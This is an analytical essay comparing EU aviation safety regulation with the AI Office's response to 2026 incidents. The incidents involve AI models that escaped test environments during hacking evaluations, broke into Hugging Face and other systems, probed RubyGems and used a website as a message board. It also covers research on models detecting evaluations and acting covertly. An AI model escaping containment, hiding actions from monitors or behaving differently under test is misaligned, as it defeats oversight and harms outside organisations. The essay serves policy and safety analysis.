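Some of the victims' families called the return premature. Their objection has some merit because the third sensor reading was missing, although with the new software MCAS no longer depended on a single sensor.

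EASA said afterwards that it would do more of its own checks on American designs, but it still relies on the FAA for much of the work. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, EASA adopted the FAA's emergency directive. This was reasonable, since no airline in the EU flew that configuration, and fully reviewing every foreign aircraft a second time would take staff away from European projects.

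### The AI incidents of 2026

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reports that on 21 July OpenAI took responsibility for a security incident that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had made public the week before. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, the models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then disclosed that one of its own models had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations.

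Two more OpenAI cases came to light in September. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit security flaws. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. In the other case, OpenAI's agents had used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

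Under the AI Act, OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in, but it filed no formal report about RubyGems, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv, or about the German website. An airliner crash becomes public within hours, but months passed before anyone outside OpenAI described what had happened at RubyGems.

### What the Commission did

In late July, the Commission could not yet enforce the rules on models. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that "Europe's response to it has been silence" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A Commission official told Soares that the Office planned a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

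The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August, and it sent its first general requests for information later that month. In early September, it urged AI companies to take incident reporting seriously. On 11 September, spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" (quoted by Cornelißen) and mentioned the power to recall models.

OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile given the AI Office documents voluntarily. According to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the Office judged these documents insufficient and sent both companies requests for information about the incidents. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported these requests on 9 October. The same day, Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the August requests also covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

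Rhein-Zeitung also reported that she had urged companies to release new models only after they pass safety tests. The advice is sensible but doesn't address these incidents, which happened during tests.

In November, the Commission asked both companies for more. According to Uuk, it wanted to know:

- how many incidents there had been;
- where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices;
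- whether new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, as some reports suggested.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By 6 December, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings, order or fine in these cases.

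It has been 138 days since OpenAI's disclosure, and EASA took 134 days to ground the MAX after the first crash. The comparison is partly unfair to the AI Office, because nobody is known to have died in the AI incidents. But it also understates EASA's response, which included a binding order within about ten days of the crash, although that order proved inadequate.

### Does the AI Act cover a model before its release?

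Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before they reach the market. Parliament and the Council wanted to protect research and innovation. Without this exclusion, every university group or start-up with an unfinished model might have to comply with product rules. Lawyers quoted in the October press coverage argue that the exclusion puts the companies' internal tests beyond the Commission's reach.

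OpenAI and Anthropic have a good case under the text. The word "any" is broad, and the definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. The exclusion doesn't apply to tests in "real-world conditions", but the Act's definition of such tests limits how much this helps the Commission. It covers temporary trials of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data. The companies could argue that they planned a test in a closed environment and that the escape was an accident.

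The contrary reading is based on Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. If the exemption covered everything that happens during development, the word "development" in Article 55 would mean very little. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

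The rest of the Act partly supports this view. A provider may have to notify the Commission of a powerful model while still training it, so at least one duty can start before release. The preamble also states that systemic risks can arise throughout a model's life.

A defence lawyer would answer that "development" in Article 55 can have a narrower meaning. If a company trains a model on dangerous data and the model later helps a customer build a weapon, the risk comes from development, but the harm happens after release. On that reading, Article 55 doesn't conflict with the exemption, and the Commission still has no power over the test.

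Whether the exemption for work before market release applies may depend on which models were involved. It would not cover a version already on sale in the EU. PYMNTS describes the OpenAI models as pre-release, while Stan reports that one of the two was Sol, the company's flagship. Cornelißen notes that the Commission refused to say which versions were available in the EU.

Even for an unreleased model, the Commission could build a narrower case. Suppose the model escapes from a test environment, and the company has a closely related model with similar abilities on the market. The company has then learned something about the released model too. If it doesn't update that model's risk assessment, the Commission can fault it for the omission, because the released model is on the market. Answers to the November questions about changes to risk assessment would provide the right evidence.

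The Commission could also argue that a company put a model on the market by using it internally, because that use affected people's rights in the EU. An agent that copied Europeans' personal data might meet that condition. But the Commission would need facts about the victims to make this argument, which may be one reason it asked where the incidents had affected the EU.

The fines apply only from 2 August 2026, so OpenAI could argue that they can't cover its conduct in July. The Commission would have a stronger case against failures that continued after that date, such as an outdated risk assessment or missing safeguards.

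The companies' reading of Article 2(8) is probably better for a test of a model that no customer could use. The Commission has a stronger case where it can connect the test to a model on the market. EU courts have not ruled on the question.

A win for the companies would not make the break-ins lawful. Article 2(8) itself requires research and testing to comply with other EU law. But criminal laws on hacking usually require intent, which is hard to attribute to anyone when an agent acts in a way its developers didn't want. Victims seeking compensation must rely mainly on national law, as the Commission has withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament. One of these gaps is the question of who is responsible for harm during tests, before any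 product is on sale.

### What people have to report

In aviation, Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 requires pilots, maintenance engineers, air traffic controllers and other staff to report events that may pose a significant safety risk. A separate list names the events, such as a fire warning or a loss of separation between two aircraft. Staff have 72 hours to report, normally to their employer, which then has another 72 hours to inform the authority. People can report anything else voluntarily.

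The reports go into national databases and a shared European repository. If ten mechanics in different countries each find a loose connector on the same type of aircraft, EASA's analysts can see a pattern that the mechanics may miss.

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025, only China and the EU had such a mandate for general-purpose AI. The EU was early to require reporting, but its definition of a serious incident is narrow and vague.

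DLA Piper (2025) says the definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. It adds that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague. The definition also refers to an incident or malfunction of an AI "system", while Article 55 is about models.

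An agent that enters another company's server, looks around and leaves may have caused none of these harms, but it has shown that it can escape, and the AI Office needs to know that. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents might not be. OpenAI also seems to read the duty narrowly, as Euractiv points out, since it reported only the most serious of its known incidents.

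The Code of Practice partly fills this gap. It also treats serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model as incidents to report, normally within five days. But the Code is voluntary, and its use of "serious" is also open to interpretation.

| | Aviation | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Individual staff and their organisations | The provider |
| What they must report | Listed events that may pose a significant risk, even without damage | Serious incidents |
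| Deadline | 72 hours for the person, then 72 hours for the organisation | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Near misses | Included | Not clearly included |
| Follow-up | First analysis within 30 days, final one normally within three months | Regular updates and a final report under the Code |

Mandatory reports don't always work in aviation either. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, but that crew regained control and landed safely. Indonesian investigators found that the captain's written report left out important details, including the stall warning. Engineers didn't recognise how serious the problem was, and the aircraft took off again the next morning.

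The AI Office could easily copy the aviation list by issuing a short guideline that names events providers should always report, such as a model leaving its test environment, contacting an outside system without permission or hiding its actions from its monitors. A guideline can't extend the legal duty, but it would give the Office a clear expectation to cite when a company fails to report.

### Protection for people who report

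EU aviation law protects people who report their own mistakes. An employer may not punish staff on the basis of a report, and Member States generally may not start proceedings over an unintentional breach they know about only from a report. A mechanic who realises at home that he may have left a tool in an engine can call his employer without expecting to lose his job. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations or a severe disregard of an obvious risk.

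The AI Office has a whistleblower tool that people can use anonymously. Mätzler mentions it together with a complaint tool and a channel for companies that build on others' models. The EU's whistleblower directive protects workers who reveal an employer's wrongdoing from dismissal and other retaliation, and since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act.

A whistleblower usually has to conclude that the company is breaking the law, while an aviation employee reports an event and leaves others to interpret it. An engineer who sees a test agent contact an unknown server may not know whether the company has infringed Article 55. EU whistleblower protection is also hard to enforce for someone who works in San Francisco under an American contract, as the most useful witnesses often do.

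Companies have another reason to keep quiet about incidents, because the Commission can use the facts in a report when it considers a fine, even though its reporting template makes clear, according to act legal, that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in and now faces a possible investigation of it. The Commission could publicly promise to treat prompt and complete reports as a reason for a lower fine, and late ones as a reason for a higher fine. Full immunity would be a mistake, because a company could then escape punishment for recklessness by filing a report.

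### Who investigates

After an air accident in the EU, a national safety investigation authority, such as France's BEA, investigates. EU law makes it independent of the aviation regulator and gives it access to the wreckage and flight recorders. Its task is to prevent further accidents, and it may not assign blame. EASA can advise the investigators but doesn't direct them, so they can criticise EASA's certification work.

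Indonesia and Ethiopia led the investigations of the two MAX crashes. The BEA read out the Ethiopian aircraft's flight recorders in Paris, which gave investigators early evidence that the two accidents were similar. Independent investigators can still disagree. When Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022, the BEA and its American counterpart complained that it included too little about the crew's actions.

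No such body exists for AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026, but it had no legal right to the evidence. The AI Office can demand evidence, but it also supervises the company and prepares any fine. If the Office had missed an obvious warning in a model report it received before an incident, it would have to examine its own mistake.

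A permanent AI investigation authority would have little to do in most months. The Commission could instead use its power to appoint independent experts, asking two or three members of the scientific panel to write a public report after each major incident. The published version would have to omit the company's secrets, as accident reports often omit confidential business information.

### Criticism from Parliament

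Axel Voss, a member of the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, accused the Commission of failing to keep up with AI. According to Uuk, he said its working methods didn't suit such fast developments and that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. He also complained that it had neglected AI liability. Other members have proposed adding liability rules to the Act.

Two more members, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined civil society groups in an open letter to EU leaders. The signatories want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations of the models and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the strictest duties rely on providers' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to check those claims, for example on computing power and test results.

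The Commission answers that it is already enforcing the law. "It's not just a set of rules on paper anymore," Regnier said in September. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying in Dublin on 14 October that the Commission was ready to "take all necessary steps" to make companies comply.

Both sides are partly right. The Commission has used its powers to demand information, which it could not do before August. But demanding information is the lightest of those powers, and Voss was asking for faster action. The critics have not shown that a faster inquiry would have prevented any of the known incidents, most of which took place before the powers existed.

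### Powers, staff or unclear law?

The 138 days after OpenAI's disclosure fall into three periods.

| Period in 2026 | Length | What the Commission did | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July to 2 August | 12 days | Informal contact | Missing powers |
| 2 August to 9 October | 68 days | General requests, then requests about the incidents | Limited staff and a preference for dialogue |
| 9 October to 6 December | 58 days | Further questions and assessment of the answers | Unclear law and limited staff |

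Missing powers explain only the first 12 days. What the Commission can achieve now is also limited, because its strongest order keeps a model off the EU market. If a company tests an unreleased model in California, a ban on selling it in Europe doesn't stop the test. EASA couldn't have stopped Boeing's test flights in the United States either, but it could stop the MAX from carrying passengers in Europe, where Europeans were in danger. A sales ban gives Europeans less protection from an AI agent that escapes during a test, because the agent can reach a European server from anywhere.

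The effect of staff shortages is harder to measure. Uuk cites a New York Times report that staffing and budget limits have hampered enforcement. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that had called for early use of the powers, told Soares that the small team should focus on the few providers with the most capable models.

But a few people can write a request for information in days. The Commission had known about the Hugging Face incident since July and was already in contact with both companies. Its decision to accept voluntary documents first probably caused more delay in August and September than a lack of staff did. Staff numbers matter more now, because the Office has to check technical answers from two companies with far more engineers than it has.

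The main reason for caution about the next step is that the law is unclear. The Commission can ask a company a question while knowing little, but it needs a solid legal theory to impose a fine that the company will challenge in court. If it lost its first case on Article 2(8), every provider could treat internal testing as outside the Act, so it makes sense to spend some weeks choosing the strongest facts.

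These problems need different remedies. The 2027 budget can pay for more technical staff, and the Commission can decide on its own to send formal requests sooner next time. Only the EU courts can settle what Article 2(8) currently means. If they side with the companies, Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act, for example by requiring providers of the most capable models to contain those models during tests and report every escape.

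## Does the aviation comparison hold for AI models?

In 2023, the European Parliament voted for an AI Office with legal personality and its own staff. Small technology companies also supported the idea. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *The case for an EU AI Agency* cites an open letter in which 60 companies and business associations asked for a central body that would do more than monitor compliance. The final AI Act instead left the Office inside the Commission.

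The argument for making the AI Office more like EASA has four premises:

1. EASA performs well because of its institutional form.
2. Authorities can assess general-purpose models in the way they assess aircraft.
3. The AI Office's weaknesses come from its form.
4. Changing the form would cost less than it gains.

### How much of air safety is EASA's work?

The risk of dying on an airline flight had fallen by almost three-quarters before EASA opened in 2003. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), found that accidents and attacks killed one passenger per 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977, one per 1.3 million in 1988–1997 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

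Other countries also have good air safety records with differently structured regulators. The US Federal Aviation Administration is part of the Department of Transportation, and Japan's Civil Aviation Bureau is part of a ministry, much as the AI Office is part of DG CONNECT. Neither of Japan's two largest airlines has lost a passenger in a crash since 1985. All these authorities approve aircraft designs before the aircraft carry passengers, so prior approval looks more important to air safety than legal personality.

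Aviation regulators have also had a lot of help. Engineers have studied metal fatigue in jet airliners since the Comet crashes of 1954, and investigators have decades of flight recorder data. The Chicago Convention of 1944 led to common international standards for airworthiness. Even if an airline did nothing wrong, the Montreal Convention makes it liable, up to a fixed amount, for a passenger's death or injury in an accident. Airlines have their own reasons to be careful, because a crash can kill their crew, destroy an expensive aircraft and frighten customers.

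AI has weaker versions of all these protections. The engineering is young, no treaty sets detailed safety standards for models, and the EU has dropped its proposed liability directive. An AI company's worst accident may also harm people who never dealt with it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in which Hugging Face had no part. EASA deserves less credit for air safety than its admirers give it, but AI may need a strong regulator more than aviation does because it has fewer other protections.

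Some evidence suggests that independence itself helps. *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, reviews the research. One study of competition authorities in 30 countries found that formally independent ones had a better reputation for the quality of their work, as did larger ones. Other studies found that the benefit disappears if a government grants independence on paper but keeps control in practice. Research on energy, telecoms and financial regulators found either a positive effect from independence or none. None of these studies examined product safety, and reputation is an imperfect measure of quality.

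### The one-in-a-billion target

Aviation engineers call the effect of one or more faults on an aircraft a "failure condition". A catastrophic one, such as the loss of all flight controls, normally destroys the aircraft and kills people. On large aeroplanes, no single failure may cause a catastrophic failure condition, and any such condition must be "extremely improbable", which means an average probability of the order of 10^-9 (one in a billion) per flight hour or less.

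European authorities derived the 10^-9 figure from accident records. Serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems had caused roughly a tenth of them. *AMJ 25.1309*, older joint European guidance, therefore set a combined limit of 10^-7 per hour for all such failures on a new design. But nobody could check a design against that limit before analysing every system on the aircraft. The guidance therefore assumed, "arbitrarily", that an aeroplane has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of the limit, or 10^-9 per hour.

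Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, defines an extremely improbable failure condition as one that nobody expects to occur during the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type.

Suppose airlines operate 1,000 aircraft of one type, and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years:

- 1,000 × 3,000 × 30 = 9 × 10^7 flight hours
- 9 × 10^7 × 10^-9 = 0.09 expected events for each failure condition

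The chance of at least one such event is about 8.6%, so the fleet would probably retire without one. However, if all 100 failure conditions were exactly at the limit, the fleet would have nine catastrophic failures on average. With 10,000 aircraft, each condition would cause an average of 0.9 events, which hardly fits the verbal definition. The target is a maximum for designers, and the real rates should be well below it for most conditions.

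Nobody can prove a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour by testing. Since *n* failure-free hours support an upper limit of about 3/*n*, the test would have to run for three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one rig. Engineers instead measure how often the parts fail and calculate the rate for the whole system. If two independent hydraulic pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in a given hour is 10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10.

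This calculation depends on the pumps failing independently. If contaminated fluid disables both once in ten million hours, the true rate is about 10^-7 per hour, 100 times the limit.

### Where aviation has no number either

EASA doesn't ask manufacturers to estimate how often pilots make mistakes. In its guidance accompanying *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, the agency accepts that no validated method can reliably predict the probability of crew errors. Manufacturers must instead help crews notice and correct their mistakes, or limit the effects. In this requirement, EASA assumes that crews act in good faith and excludes errors that result from violence or threats.

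The 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when a safety analysis depends on how people respond. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly to an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight, so it rated such an activation as less than catastrophic. The one-in-a-billion limit therefore didn't apply.

Software is another exception. It doesn't wear out, and a programming error produces the same fault whenever the right conditions occur. EASA explained, in response to objections from Airbus, that for development errors "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the development process. The most critical software needs the highest level, Level A. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) recognises an industry standard that sets 71 objectives for reaching Level A.

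EASA relies on calculated failure rates for pumps and wiring, but approves software largely based on how the company developed and tested it.

### Why nobody can state a rate for a model

A failure rate needs a unit of exposure and a list of possible failures. Flight hours are fairly similar, whereas an hour of a model's operation might mean one person asking about recipes or thousands of agents writing and running code. Aircraft engineers can go through an aeroplane's functions and ask what happens if each one fails, but a general-purpose model has no fixed list of functions, and customers connect it to tools the provider has never seen.

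Agents, which pursue a goal with little human oversight, widen the range of uses further. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that the EU adopted the AI Act before agents were widely used, and that the Act faces significant obstacles in dealing with them.

Misuse causes a different problem from random failure because attackers look for weak points, so how well a safeguard works depends on who is testing it. Suppose a model's safeguards fail on one harmful request in a million. Someone who made 20 such requests a day would need about 137 years, on average, to get an answer. An attacker who used a program to send ten million variations could expect ten answers, and could then share the successful wording with others.

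Aviation deals with deliberate attacks mainly through separate security rules, such as passenger screening and locked cockpit doors. The AI Office can't leave misuse to separate rules, because misuse is central to most of the risks in the Code of Practice.

A wing also bends the same way on a test rig as in flight, while a language model may behave differently if it detects a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group 0.92.

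In 2025, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across their tests. But the trained model also recognised tests more often, and the researchers found that this recognition itself reduced covert behaviour, so they couldn't tell how much of the improvement would last in ordinary use.

Providers also update their models so often that all this evidence expires quickly.

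AI models have one statistical advantage, which is their heavy use. If a chatbot has a billion conversations a day, one day without a certain failure supports an upper limit of about three such failures per billion conversations. This works well for failures that people notice, such as a crash or an obviously wrong answer, but not for a conversation that gives a weapon-maker the missing step, because the user won't report it.

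### Research that narrows the gap

Researchers have made some progress in predicting rare failures. Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful answer, even when the probability was tiny. They found that the highest probabilities rose in a regular pattern as they added prompts. This let them forecast failures for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested, much as engineers estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The forecast assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts, so a new method of attack can make it wrong.

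Others have borrowed the safety case from industries such as nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Goemans and colleagues (2024) drafted a template for arguing that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks. The developer identifies the ways an attack could happen, then shows that the model fails tasks chosen to represent them. This argument fails once a model can do the tasks, and it has been hard to make for the leading models since the break-ins of 2026.

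A capable model needs an argument about its safeguards instead. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which testers first measure how much effort it takes to get around a model's protections. The developer then estimates how many would-be attackers that effort would deter, and updates the estimate while the model is in use.

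A simple calculation of this kind might assume that 1,000 people a year would try to misuse a model for a serious attack. If safeguards made 95% of them give up and 1% of the rest succeeded, there would be 0.5 attacks a year. With 5,000 attempts, there would be 2.5. Nobody knows the number of attempts, so the result isn't a measured rate like the failure rate of a hydraulic pump. But a regulator can see which assumption matters most and ask the company to defend it.

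| | Aircraft hardware | Aircraft software | General-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Measured failure rates, combined by calculation | Controlled development and testing | Capability tests, attacks on safeguards, safety cases |
| Target for the worst failures | About 10^-9 per flight hour | Highest level of confidence in the process | None agreed |
| Deliberate attacks | Mostly under security rules | Under cybersecurity rules | A central part of the assessment |
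| When the evidence expires | When the design or its use changes | When the software or its use changes | When the model, its tools or attack methods change |

Authorities can't assess AI models the way they assess pumps, but they could assess them somewhat as they assess aircraft software. EASA approves that software without a failure rate for it, so a regulator doesn't always need one. However, airliners have flown for decades with software that companies developed under aviation standards, and the Code of Practice has no comparable record.

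### Which weaknesses come from the AI Office's form?

Most of the AI Office's known weaknesses have causes other than its position inside the Commission.

| Weakness | Main cause | Remedy without a new agency |
|---|---|---|
| About 40 people in the AI Safety unit | Budget and slow hiring | More posts and faster selection |
| Many specialists must leave after six years | Type of contract | Permanent posts |
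| No approval before a model's release | The AI Act | Amend the Act |
| No inspections or daily penalties in model cases | The AI Act | Amend the Act |
| Doubt about tests of unreleased models | Wording of the AI Act | A court ruling or an amendment |
| Commissioners can influence cases | Position inside the Commission | A legal ban on instructions, which would help in part |

Money and hiring could fix the first two. Christoph notes that the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act had more staff than the AI Office and experience from years of competition cases. Like the AI Office, that team is part of the Commission, so being part of the Commission didn't prevent it from building expertise.

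Still, the Commission tends to understaff its enforcement teams. *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) cites a 76% staffing shortfall in its supervision of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for the largest platforms. The paper also reports that the AI Office and the teams for the two platform laws have struggled to coordinate on deepfakes, which weakens the claim that housing teams in one institution makes cooperation easy.

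Independence does not guarantee strong enforcement either. EU law requires Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many American technology companies, to be independent. Yet Zenner and Koomen cite a finding by privacy campaigner Max Schrems, one of the commission's best-known critics, that it dismissed 99.93% of complaints without a substantive decision.

More money wouldn't fix the problem of political pressure. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*, cites media reports that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, lobbied to delay an antitrust penalty against Google because it might endanger a trade truce with the US. Bruegel gives an example from 2021, when the Commission suspended work on a digital levy after pressure from the US.

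Bruegel uses game theory to explain why an independent agency might resist such threats better. Suppose the EU gains 3 points and the US loses 2 when the EU enforces a rule against an American company. If the US retaliates with a trade war, the EU loses another 5 and the US another 4. If the Commission expects retaliation, it backs down, because enforcement would leave the EU with 3 − 5 = −2 points and doing nothing would leave it with 0. If an agency makes the decision and trade officials can't stop it, retaliation only increases the American loss from 2 to 6, so the US has little reason to carry out its threat.

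The model leaves out some reasons for retaliation. A US government might retaliate to please its own voters or to pressure the EU into changing the law itself. In January 2026, the US threatened the United Kingdom over an investigation of X by Ofcom, a regulator that British ministers don't control.

Bruegel also found no evidence so far that the Commission had enforced its digital laws incorrectly, although it is hard to prove that an authority should have opened a case and didn't. Interference is a real risk, but so far the visible damage to AI cases has come from staff shortages and unclear law.

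### What a new agency would gain and cost

Pavlidis (2024), in *Guardians of the Digital Frontier*, proposed an EU agency for AI before the AI Act was final. He modelled it on banking supervision, where the European Central Bank has supervised the most important banks since 2014 and national authorities supervise most others. The AI agency would supervise high-risk companies itself and help national authorities supervise the rest. This would stop companies from choosing the country with the weakest supervisor.

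He expected objections about national sovereignty, red tape and harm to innovation. He answered that the agency should be agile, work closely with Member States and be open to public scrutiny, but he did not explain how to create such an agency.

Pavlidis returned to the subject in 2025, after the EU had created the AI Office, and argued that a stronger agency could make policy more coherent, improve risk assessment and support international cooperation. But his original point about weak national supervisors hardly applies to general-purpose models, because the Commission already supervises them for the whole EU. He also wants the agency to serve Europe's technological sovereignty, which could give it the same conflict between promotion and regulation that DG CONNECT has.

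Novelli and colleagues compared three designs: keeping AI regulation in the Commission, moving it to an agency, or combining a Commission department with one or more agencies. They thought the combination would be the most robust. They also called a separate agency a "potentially more effective" form for the AI Office, because an agency would have a clear mission, more distance from the Commission's politics and the power to make binding decisions.

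They also saw dangers in separation. An agency might drift away from EU policy, lose touch with other institutions, or reduce its workload by declaring itself responsible only for "pure AI". To prevent drift, they suggested that the Commission keep units that duplicate some of the agency's work. That could be expensive, because both bodies would be trying to hire the same few specialists.

Bruegel recommends an independent agency for the Digital Services Act but does not recommend one for the AI Act for now. The rules on AI are still changing, and officials who enforce them can help the Commission write better ones. If those officials moved to an agency, the Commission would lose their knowledge. Bruegel expects a new agency to take three or four years to set up.

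If the Commission waited for its August 2029 report, legislation then took two years and preparations took another four, the agency would be ready in August 2035. Zenner, who runs Axel Voss's office in the European Parliament, and Koomen want to start much sooner by converting an existing body, the European Health and Digital Executive Agency, during the EU's 2028–2034 budget period. It already has offices in Brussels, as well as personnel and accounting systems, but it manages spending programmes and would need a new founding law before it could impose fines.

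The proposed Digital Enforcement Agency would have 450 to 500 staff and would also enforce the laws on platforms. It would have 140 people for AI models and data processing, based on ten staff for each supervised company, a ratio taken from the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority. About 350 of the agency's staff would come from the Commission's enforcement units, a figure that includes planned posts.

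One reply to the concern about unsettled rules is that the relevant parts of the AI Act will have been in force for two years when the new budget period starts. Two years of cases should answer some legal questions, but they won't slow the technology's development.

Under their plan, the Commission would still decide which models pose systemic risk, while the agency would investigate companies and impose fines. Both jobs need people who understand what models can do. If 10 of the AI Safety unit's 40 staff remained at the Commission, the agency would start with 30, or 2.5 people for each of 12 companies instead of 3.3. The agency would also have less discretion than the Commission has, because of the Meroni doctrine.

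Politics may prevent any of this. Bertuzzi reports that the Commission and Member States have been reluctant to give up powers, and that Member States don't want to pay for an expensive new body. Koomen warned that the next good opportunity would come only in seven years, with the following EU budget.

A move would probably do more harm than good in the next few years, because a small team would have to deal with contracts, offices and new procedures during its first important cases. That judgement should change if evidence emerges that commissioners blocked a well-founded case, since extra staff would not solve that problem.

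### Borrowing parts of the aviation system

The EU could copy some useful features of EASA without creating an agency.

The AI Office's scientists could form a service whose head has a fixed term and takes no instructions on technical findings. The Commission's competition department already has a chief economist who gives an opinion separate from the case team's. The AI service could go further and publish a summary of each finding. Commissioners would still decide whether to restrict a model, but they would have to explain their decision if the service had called the model dangerous. The legislature should put these protections in the AI Act, because a future Commission could easily reverse an internal decision.

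At EASA's average staff cost of about €165,000 per position, the 140 people in Zenner and Koomen's plan would cost €23.1 million a year. If 12 companies split this equally, each would pay a fee of about €1.9 million a year, which the largest providers could easily afford. The anti-money-laundering authority bases its fees on each bank's size and risk, and a similar formula would protect smaller AI companies.

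Novelli and colleagues suggest handling updates with a method adapted from medicine, in which a company describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. The regulator checks this plan once, and the company can then make those changes without a new assessment. The proposal was meant for high-risk AI systems, but the AI Office could use the same idea for models. A plan might cover faster responses or additional languages, while a new ability to act without supervision would need a new assessment.

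The legislature could require a provider to get the AI Office's approval before releasing a model that is clearly more capable than any already on the market. The provider would submit a safety case, and the Office would have, say, 60 days to accept it, ask for more evidence or refuse. Other models would stay under the present system.

Even this would need more people. If 12 companies each released three such models a year, and each review took six specialists three months, the work would require 36 × 6 × 0.25 = 54 full-time staff. Limiting approval to 12 models a year would reduce that to 18, nearly half of the present AI Safety unit.

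Companies might also release their best models later in Europe, or not at all. That would deprive European hospitals and researchers of useful tools, and security teams of the models they need to find weaknesses before attackers do. An approval could give users false confidence if the tests were poor, and it wouldn't have prevented the break-ins of 2026.

The Office could limit these problems by starting with requirements that inspectors can check fairly reliably, such as protecting model weights against theft and giving qualified outside testers enough time and access. It could then add pass marks for dangerous capabilities one at a time, as researchers develop tests that give the same result in different laboratories.
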